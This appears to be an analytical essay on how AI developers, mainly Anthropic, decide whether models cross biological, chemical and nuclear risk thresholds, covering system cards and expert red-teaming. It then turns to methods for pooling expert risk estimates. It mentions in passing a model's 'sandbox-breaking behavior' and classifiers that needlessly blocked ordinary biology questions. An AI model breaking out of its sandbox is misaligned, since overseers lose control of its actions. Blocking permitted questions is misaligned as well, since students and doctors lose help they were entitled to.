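In October 2024, Anthropic had stopped relying on test results specified in advance and begun requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If the evidence was unclear, the company could not make that case, and the stricter safeguards applied. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect eight days before the release and made only a minor change to the rules.

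Experts contributed mainly by red-teaming the model, which means trying to obtain dangerous help from it, and by judging how useful its answers would be to an attacker. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) also covers the Virology Capabilities Test, questions about biological weapons, and long virology tasks that SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the research company Signature Science helped to develop.

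In another trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent. The graders judged only written plans, so the 2.5-fold difference doesn't show how much more likely an attack would be to succeed. Active Site's laboratory trial that summer found no gain on its main measure with models of the same generation.

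Anthropic's policy gave the final decision to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan. The company did not publish any estimate from its experts of the probability that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts agreed with one another or would have made the same decision.

Deciding to use safeguards also did not ensure that they ran everywhere. The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check conversations and block dangerous ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its *Risk Report* in August 2026.

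### Why doubt can be enough

A company can reasonably add safeguards when it thinks a model is probably harmless. Leaving a dangerous model unguarded may cost far more than guarding a safe one, so safeguards are worthwhile if

p × H × r > C

where p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, H is the yearly harm to expect if it is over the threshold and has no safeguards, r is the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C is their yearly cost. Suppose that H is $1 billion, the safeguards would prevent 80 percent of it, and they cost $40 million. They are then worthwhile if p is above 5 percent. A panel could be 90 percent sure that the model is safe and still have good reason to recommend them.

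Disagreement among experts can have the same effect. If two of ten equally credible specialists are convinced that a model is over the threshold and the other eight are convinced that it is not, the probability that it is over is about 20 percent. Anthropic's rule would still require safeguards for the model, but a rule that required proof of danger would not.

OpenAI used similar reasoning in July 2025, two months after the Opus 4 release. It classified ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August. Much as at Anthropic, an internal safety group advises OpenAI's leaders, who make the decision. Also in August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning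 level, which the company sets below its threshold to allow time for further testing.

Precautionary classifiers that stop attackers also stop some students and doctors. Anthropic's public Fable 5 model switched to a less capable model when a classifier flagged a question about biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut these switches by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Many of the affected questions were about ordinary matters such as symptoms and laboratory results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a further 40 percent fall in biology blocks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, which was released in November. Anthropic says that the newer safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean that many of the earlier interruptions were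 avoidable.

### The system cards of 2026

Anthropic now releases its most capable models in two forms. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards on biology, while Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for organisations the company has vetted. Each release comes with a system card, a document on testing that covers both forms.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the lower threshold, but it treats Mythos 5.1 as having passed. The executive summary says that the model has CB-1 capabilities, while the section on automated tests concludes only that it "may" have them. People who read only the summary will wrongly think the experts settled the question.

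The tests for the lower threshold now provide little new information. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the human virologists' average, and it passed Anthropic's mark of 0.80 on both long virology tasks. The safeguards are already in place, so only a low score might matter, because it could justify removing them.

Anthropic relies mostly on people for the harder decision, which is about the higher threshold. In the September tests, specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence developed attack scenarios with the model. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but another gave it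 a 0. The panel is so small that its result depends heavily on who takes part. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

A separate exercise gave a less reassuring result. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists. These two teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the generalists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. AI seems to have largely closed the gap between a generalist and a specialist on this problem. No world-leading expert took part, so the exercise does not show whether AI could replace one.

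Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the higher threshold, citing the model's lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only experts would catch. It still applied the wider restrictions on biology it had introduced with the previous model, Mythos 5. In an outside review, MCNAIR objects that the decision rests mostly on the model's failures in tests run by people. This reliance is hard to avoid when models do so well on automated tests, but it gives a few small panels great influence.

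Mythos 5 had been a closer case. In its June system card, Anthropic called the finding that Mythos 5 was below the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the 2025 policy, a model reached the higher threshold if it could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons, and Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 comes close to that. But the company had revised the threshold on 26 May, shortly before the June card. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new wording covers only whether AI replaces scarce experts and ignores other ways it could help. Anthropic says it revised the wording to match the danger more closely. Both may be right, since the new threshold could be both more precise and higher.

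The November card for Mythos 5.2 describes two more exercises, each with 16 participants. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is below the higher threshold but complains that Anthropic has never said what result would put the model above it.

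Anthropic says it does not set in advance which results would cross a threshold because tests change quickly and can miss new dangers or raise false alarms. This is a fair objection to writing scores into a policy that has to last for years, but a weaker one to stating, a few weeks before testing one model, which ratings would count as crossing the threshold. Active Site took a similar precaution when it registered its trial's main measure in advance.

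### The company as judge

If doubt can trigger safeguards and the company decides how much doubt is enough, outsiders cannot predict its decisions or show that it broke its own rule. So far, published decisions have mostly erred towards caution. But a company that was short of money or behind its competitors could use the same freedom to decide that the evidence doesn't call for safeguards.

At Anthropic, internal specialists draft the regular risk reports and usually seek comments from outside experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide, and afterwards inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. A report needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the executives are still bound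 by the company's promise to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models over the weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

Outside review of the weapons findings is mostly optional. METR (2026) reviewed only the section of the February risk report on AI that automates research. The policy requires a full outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. The trust can also request one. According to a securities filing that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic determined in November that it had met the research threshold, based on its expectations for future models. Anthropic would have to send any heavily redacted report on those models, including the chapters on weapons, to outside reviewers.

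In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic called for a law that would make AI developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on test results.

### Nuclear weapons and classified expertise

A company's own specialists can test a model on much of biology because most biological research is public. But under American law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. Staff without clearance therefore cannot write realistic test questions about nuclear weapons, and might not recognise a dangerous answer.

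Since 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The NNSA's specialists test Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect secrets, they give Anthropic only general results and advice, and Anthropic does not publish the findings. When it released Opus 4, Anthropic did not run its own tests for nuclear risks.

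The partnership also produced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that it could share with uncleared staff, and Anthropic used the list to write test conversations. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in early tests. It would have been less accurate if it had relied on a model's knowledge alone, because the specialists could show how a student's question differs from an attacker's without revealing secrets.

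Accuracy on test conversations does not show how the classifier performs in use, where worrying conversations are very rare. Suppose one nuclear conversation in 10,000 is worrying, and the classifier catches 95 percent of these but also flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. About 99 of every 100 flagged conversations would then be harmless, and someone would have to review them or accept the mistakes.

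Outsiders cannot check the NNSA's questions, its standard for an acceptable answer or the results. A model may also do badly on a classified test only because its training data contained no secrets, and such a result would not show that its safeguards work. Even Anthropic has to take the specialists' judgement largely on trust. That may be unavoidable, but a second team with security clearances could repeat the tests and publish only whether it agreed.

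Anthropic's scaling policy sets no threshold for nuclear risks, but Anthropic says the separate framework it published to comply with California's law covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

### Government testers

Britain and the United States each have an institute that tests AI models and can draw on specialists whom companies cannot easily hire. In November 2024 the American institute set up a task force on AI and national security with members from the Departments of Defense, Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The task force can therefore draw on weapons laboratories for expertise in nuclear materials and a health agency for expertise in pathogens. In June 2025 the US government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it to focus on risks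 such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

Britain's AI Security Institute works with the country's cybersecurity agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, whose scientists study chemical and biological weapons for the armed forces. The institute's own biologists ran its studies on whether AI helps non-experts plan and carry out laboratory work.

The institutes' findings reach the public mainly through the companies. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on red-teaming with CAISI for what was then the next level of biological risk. The September card has no such section in its chapter on weapons. The British institute, METR and a company called Frontier Design tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. Neither institute has the legal power to stop a release, so their specialists can influence the decision only by persuading the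 company.

### What the law requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to Anterola and colleagues, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same harm thresholds.

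These levels are much lower than the harm in Anthropic's higher threshold. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people and seriously injured around 50 more, so a similar attack carried out with a model's help would probably count under California's law. But the Tokyo attack was far less deadly than COVID-19. A model could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the law without reaching a company's threshold. Anthropic deals with this by using "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense in its scaling policy and applying the legal definition in its compliance framework.

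California requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds and use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to consult outside experts, but readers can at least see which companies relied on their own staff. New York modelled the final version of its law closely on California's.

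The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's significant effects on the EU market or on matters such as public health and security, without setting a threshold for deaths or damage. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce this risk. Companies may sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires every signatory to assess the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents.

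The code requires more outside expertise than the American laws do. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter when testing for weapons risks, because few people have both the knowledge and the security clearance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes that signatories must also base decisions to develop or release a model on whether its risks are acceptable. The companies write the criteria for acceptable risk, although the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026.

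## Comparing and combining the panels' estimates

A company or regulator that wants to compare the risk of an attack with a limit can choose from several panels' estimates, which cover periods from one year to 78. If the risk is the same every year, a probability P over T years corresponds to a yearly rate of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

The 2024 nuclear panel's estimate of 5 percent by 2045 covers about 21 years, which works out to 0.24 percent a year. The AI experts' estimate of 21 percent over five years works out to 4.6 percent a year.

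### The estimates on one scale

All the estimates in the table are medians except the last, which is a mean.

| Panel | Event | Harm required | Period | Estimate | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar Survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack by anyone | None stated | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Lugar Survey, 2005 | Biological attack by terrorists | "Numerous fatalities" | 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Tournament, 2022: nuclear experts | Nuclear catastrophe | More than 10% of humanity killed | To 2100 | 8% | 0.11% |
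| Tournament, 2022: biorisk experts | Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | More than 10% of humanity killed | To 2100 | 3% | 0.04% |
| Nuclear survey, 2024: experts | Nuclear catastrophe | More than 10 million deaths | To 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| Nuclear survey, 2024: superforecasters | Nuclear catastrophe | More than 10 million deaths | To 2045 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Biosecurity survey, 2025: experts | Human-caused epidemic, accidents included | More than 100,000 deaths | 2028 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
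| Righetti's reviewers, 2025 | Epidemic started by one to five people without AI's help | More than 10,000 deaths | One year | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| AI Delphi study, 2026 | AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 5 years | 21% | 4.6% |

The highest rate is more than 100 times the lowest, but the panels may disagree much less than this suggests, because they judged different events. A nuclear explosion that killed nobody could have counted in the Lugar Survey, while the 2024 panel considered only the risk of more than 10 million deaths. Their rates of 2.2 and 0.24 percent are compatible if about one nuclear attack in nine leads to that many deaths.

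The estimates also cover different causes. The biosecurity experts' 0.3 percent includes laboratory accidents, and the AI experts' 4.6 percent includes hacking that does only financial damage, so neither is a rate of attacks with weapons of mass destruction. The choice between mean and median also affects the comparison. The Lugar panel's mean for a nuclear attack within ten years was 29.2 percent, which gives 3.4 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent using the median.

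A constant rate is least plausible for AI. An expert who expects most of the danger in 2029 and 2030 would put the risk for 2026 far below 4.6 percent. Scouras, in *Reflections*, distrusts any projection of nuclear risk a decade or more ahead, because the world changes too quickly. He also objects to calculations that compound a steady yearly risk until disaster looks inevitable.

A common scale is more useful for checking whether estimates fit together, since an event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. The nuclear experts' rates of 0.11 and 0.24 percent meet this condition, but they imply that 44 percent of the wars that kill 10 million people also kill more than 800 million, which seems high, though the two figures come from different panels. The superforecasters' estimates fit together less well because they are about 0.05 percent for both events.

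### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Organisers also have to combine the answers within a panel. Suppose five experts put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.005, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 10 percent. Answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's second biosecurity survey suggest that a spread this wide is realistic.

The arithmetic mean of the five answers is 2.3 percent, and the median is 0.3 percent. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.0028, which is a probability of 0.28 percent. It is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, where a probability p has odds of p/(1 − p). For example, 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111.

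If the limit is 1 percent a year, the mean is more than twice the limit, while the other two results are less than a third of it. The same five answers lead to opposite decisions depending on the rule used to combine them. The choice of rule would not matter if the limit were 0.1 percent, which all three results exceed, or 5 percent, which none of them reaches. Organisers can check whether the choice matters before arguing about which rule is best.

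The next table shows how the results change when one expert changes an answer.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.28% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.005% to 0.00005% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.11% |
| Highest answer rises from 10% to 20% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 0.33% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest answer, which supplies 2 of its 2.3 percentage points. The geometric mean responds to proportional changes at either end, so one careless answer close to zero can pull it down a long way. It is undefined if one expert answers 0 percent and another 100 percent, which would have happened with all four of the Lugar Survey's ten-year questions about attacks. Neither change in the table affects the median. This protects it from careless experts, but an expert who had learned something important would have no effect on it either.

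*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that no pooling rule is right in general, because the correct one depends on how the experts arrived at their answers. The mean is correct when exactly one of several views applies and nobody knows which. For example, Aum Shinrikyo may have failed because the work is very hard or because the group lacked the right people. Someone who thinks these two explanations equally likely should average the risks they imply. The geometric mean of odds is correct when, for instance, the experts are all repeating the same evidence.

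Both kinds of average are wrong if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose two specialists start from a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, and each independently finds evidence that triples the odds. Each will report about 0.3 percent, so either average will also be about 0.3 percent, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence should say about 0.9 percent. Specialists who read the same reports and attend the same meetings will rarely have separate evidence.

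Tammet and colleagues also cite studies in which forecasting tournaments improved their scores by moving the pooled forecast further from 50 percent. Doing the same for rare events would be dangerous. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.5, for example, would cut an estimate of 0.28 percent to 0.015 percent without any new reason to think the risk was lower.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100 percent. For example, three experts might be judging which one of three groups carried out an attack. Each expert suspects a different group and gives it 50 percent, with 25 percent for each of the others. The mean is 33.3 percent for each group, which adds up to 100. The geometric mean of odds gives 32.5 percent for each, or about 97 in total, and the median gives 25 percent for each, or 75 in total.

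The essay also argues that decisions depend on probabilities themselves. Expected harm is proportional to the probability of the event, so someone who thinks each of the five experts equally likely to be right should calculate expected deaths from 2.3 percent. A commenter replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, and anyone who trusts it will waste money on tickets. The example works because anybody can calculate the odds of a lottery. An expert who answers 10 percent for an epidemic, whose odds nobody can calculate, may be confused or may have noticed something the others missed.

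Other commenters point to Metaculus, a forecasting website, where the median and the geometric mean of odds have consistently beaten the mean on yes-or-no questions. This is a good reason to prefer them for similar questions, but a weaker one for attacks with weapons of mass destruction, because a method that gives lower estimates will score well on rare events until one happens.

### Cooke's classical model

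The three rules above weight every expert equally. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. These questions are about quantities in the experts' own field that the experts do not know but the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, experts give a median estimate and a range they are 90 percent sure contains the true value.

Each expert's score combines two measures. Statistical accuracy is, roughly, the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would do at least as badly by chance. The truth should fall outside a 90 percent range about once in ten questions. A well-calibrated person has a 26 percent chance of missing at least two out of ten, but only about a 1 in 110,000 chance of missing seven or more. The full calculation also checks how often the truth lies above or below the middle value. Information measures how narrow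 the ranges are, since an expert could otherwise score well by giving ranges wide enough to cover anything. An expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × information.

Analysts give no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff. They usually choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions.

The answers to a study's main questions seldom become known, so *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the classical model with equal weights on the test questions instead. It used about 80 percent of each study's test questions to set the weights and scored the result on the rest. The classical model did better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification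 and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the classical model did better in 42 of the studies.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance by randomly shuffling the answers among the members of each panel. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95 percent of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce only two or three such studies. This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at judging how much they know.

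But much of the benefit comes simply from asking experts for ranges. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533, while combining their full ranges gave a median close to the true figure of 200. Across all the studies, the error from averaging middle values was 1.46 times the error from equally weighted ranges and 1.65 times the error from the classical model. The classical model therefore reduced error by 39 percent, not the 65 percent that Cooke and colleagues report, and equally weighted ranges reduced it by 32 percent.

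When the model beat equal weights, it did so because its ranges were much narrower. Its average statistical accuracy on the questions held back for scoring was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. An engineer may gladly accept less accuracy in return for narrower ranges, but much of the expected harm from weapons of mass destruction lies in unlikely outcomes, which narrower ranges are more likely to leave out.

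Earlier tests by other researchers gave conflicting results. Robert Clemen found the model ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and two analyses by Lin and Cheng disagreed with each other. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests were biased against the model because they removed one question at a time. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the prediction for that same question. The objection is sound, but Cooke developed the method and co-wrote both of the favourable studies.

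The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, seven experts each received all the weight with some selections of questions and none with others. In the invented panel of five, such instability could put the final estimate anywhere from 0.005 to 10 percent. Removing even one person could reverse the decision. If the expert who answered 10 percent failed the test, the mean of the other four would be 0.35 percent, under the limit of 1 percent.

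Good test questions exist for parts of the subject. Colson and Cooke highlight a study of biological agents, with 12 experts and 12 test questions, in which the weights worked well on test questions that were not used to set them. A panel on biological weapons could estimate how many laboratory infections a country recorded last year, or how many beginners succeeded in an unpublished trial. Questions that test someone's judgement of how many people will attempt an attack are much harder to find, and an expert who knows laboratories well may know little about terrorists. The forecasts of Active Site's trial came closest to such a test, and the 15 people who did best still differed widely about the risk of an outbreak.

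Most surveys of these risks would also need a different format, because they ask for the probability of a single event, whereas the classical model scores ranges for quantities, such as the number of attempts in a year. Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to large numbers of experts for this purpose, and warn that finding good test questions requires deep knowledge of the field. For nuclear deterrence, Booker recommends equal weights unless there is a good reason and a good method for distinguishing between experts. If unequal weights are necessary, she would rather take them from the experts' peers than let the analyst or decision-maker choose them.

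### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Weighting the experts' estimates differently won't help if they all make the same mistake, as most of the biosecurity specialists did in predicting when AI would match the best virologists.

A standard formula shows how much shared error reduces the value of a large panel. Suppose that every expert's error has the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of n experts is then

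(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent experts would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The 2025 biosecurity panel had 46 experts. If the correlation r between their errors is 0.3, they count as about three independent experts (m = 46 / 14.5). Recruiting 1,000 experts would raise m only to 3.3, because m can never exceed 1/r. Ten experts with a correlation of 0.1 count as about five, so a small panel drawn from separate circles can be more informative than a large one drawn from the same conferences.

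The formula assumes that all experts are equally reliable, that every pair is equally correlated and that the organisers take a simple average. Real panels contain clusters of people who trained or worked together, so some pairs are probably more correlated than others. The formula also leaves out any bias that pushes every panel in the same direction, as when worried people are more willing to take part. When answers differ by factors of hundreds, the formula works better on the logarithms of the estimates than on the estimates themselves.

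The correlation is between the experts' errors rather than their answers, so it has to be estimated from questions with known answers. Nobody can observe errors about an event that has not happened. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined where the truth fell within each expert's range in 40 panels of at least ten experts, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If that figure applied to the errors of 46 biosecurity experts, they would count as only two or three independent experts.

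Cooke also found that larger panels did not have smaller percentage errors. A few answers were wrong by such enormous factors that the average error kept growing as he added more forecasts. The formula's assumption of a stable variance therefore fails for such errors. In the 2022 tournament, the group's median was clearly more accurate than the typical participant. The two results are compatible because extreme answers have little effect on a median, and a probability cannot be wrong by more than 100 percentage points.

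Wide disagreement does not prove that experts are independent. A panel's answers can differ by a factor of 200 and still all be too high. Booker points out that experts who solve a problem in similar ways tend to reach similar answers, and that an analyst cannot tell how far their knowledge overlaps without knowing how they reasoned. The organisers therefore need the experts' reasons even if they want to publish only a number.

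### Who answered, and what record remains

| Case | Who took part | What they judged | Record of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar Survey, 2005 | 85 specialists chosen by a senator's office | Four broad kinds of attack | Charts of the answers, without reasons |
| Bioweapons Delphi, 2015 | 59 American experts from many fields | A large biological attack and who might carry it out | Wide disagreement reported after two rounds |
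| Tournament, 2022 | 80 experts and 89 superforecasters | Disasters affecting all humanity | Separate medians, with reasons except on pathogens |
| Nuclear survey, 2024 | 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters | One level of harm, and what would change the risk | Separate medians, the spread and written reasons |
| Biosecurity survey, 2025 | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | One level of harm under 13 AI scenarios | Mainly medians with confidence intervals |
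| AI Delphi study, 2026 | 272 AI specialists, at most 84 on weapons | Weapons and hacking together | Means, anonymous comments and published data |
| Asilomar, 2026 | More than 100 AI and weapons specialists | Principles | No individual answers |

The 2024 nuclear survey is the most useful of these to readers who distrust its headline estimate, because they can see how widely the answers varied and look up why. Even Lugar's bare charts were valuable, because Booker and colleagues used them to reconstruct the answers almost two decades later.

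In nearly every case, the experts were less well matched to the questions. Scouras objects to asking one expert to estimate the whole risk of nuclear use, because nobody knows enough to judge all of it, and would rather divide the problem among specialists. The objection applies equally to biological attack. Righetti's model divided the problem into parts, but each of his reviewers estimated every part.

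### One number or several

A rule that compares risk with a limit needs a single estimate of the risk. If a panel gives only a range, whoever applies the rule will choose a figure from it, and a company will be tempted to choose a low one. Scouras makes a similar argument for bringing evidence together, because otherwise people can pick the findings that suit them. Pooling estimates also improves accuracy on questions whose answers researchers can check.

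However, a pooled number can represent a view that nobody on the panel holds. If half the panel puts the yearly risk at 0.01 percent and the other half puts it at 3 percent, the mean is about 1.5 percent. Combining different groups also makes the result depend on the size of each group. A single median for everyone in the 2024 nuclear survey would probably be closer to the experts' 5 percent than to the superforecasters' 1 percent, simply because the organisers recruited more experts. Giving decision-makers all the answers, as Booker advises, avoids both problems.

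Scouras argues that even a very wide range of estimates can be useful to a government, which some people doubt. He reasons that if well-informed people cannot exclude either a high or a low risk of nuclear war, leaders have no basis for assuming that the risk is low.

The organisers should publish each group's answers and reasons, and calculate a pooled figure only for a decision that requires one. They should choose the pooling rule before they see the answers, because afterwards they will know which rule gives the result they want. If the decision is about a limit on expected harm, the mean is usually the right choice, provided they also report how much of it comes from the highest answers.

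In the example of five experts, nearly nine tenths of the mean comes from the expert who answered 10 percent, so the organisers should question that expert before anyone acts on the figure. If the expert misread the question, a corrected answer may bring the mean below the limit. If the expert has evidence that the other four lack, those four should see it and answer again.
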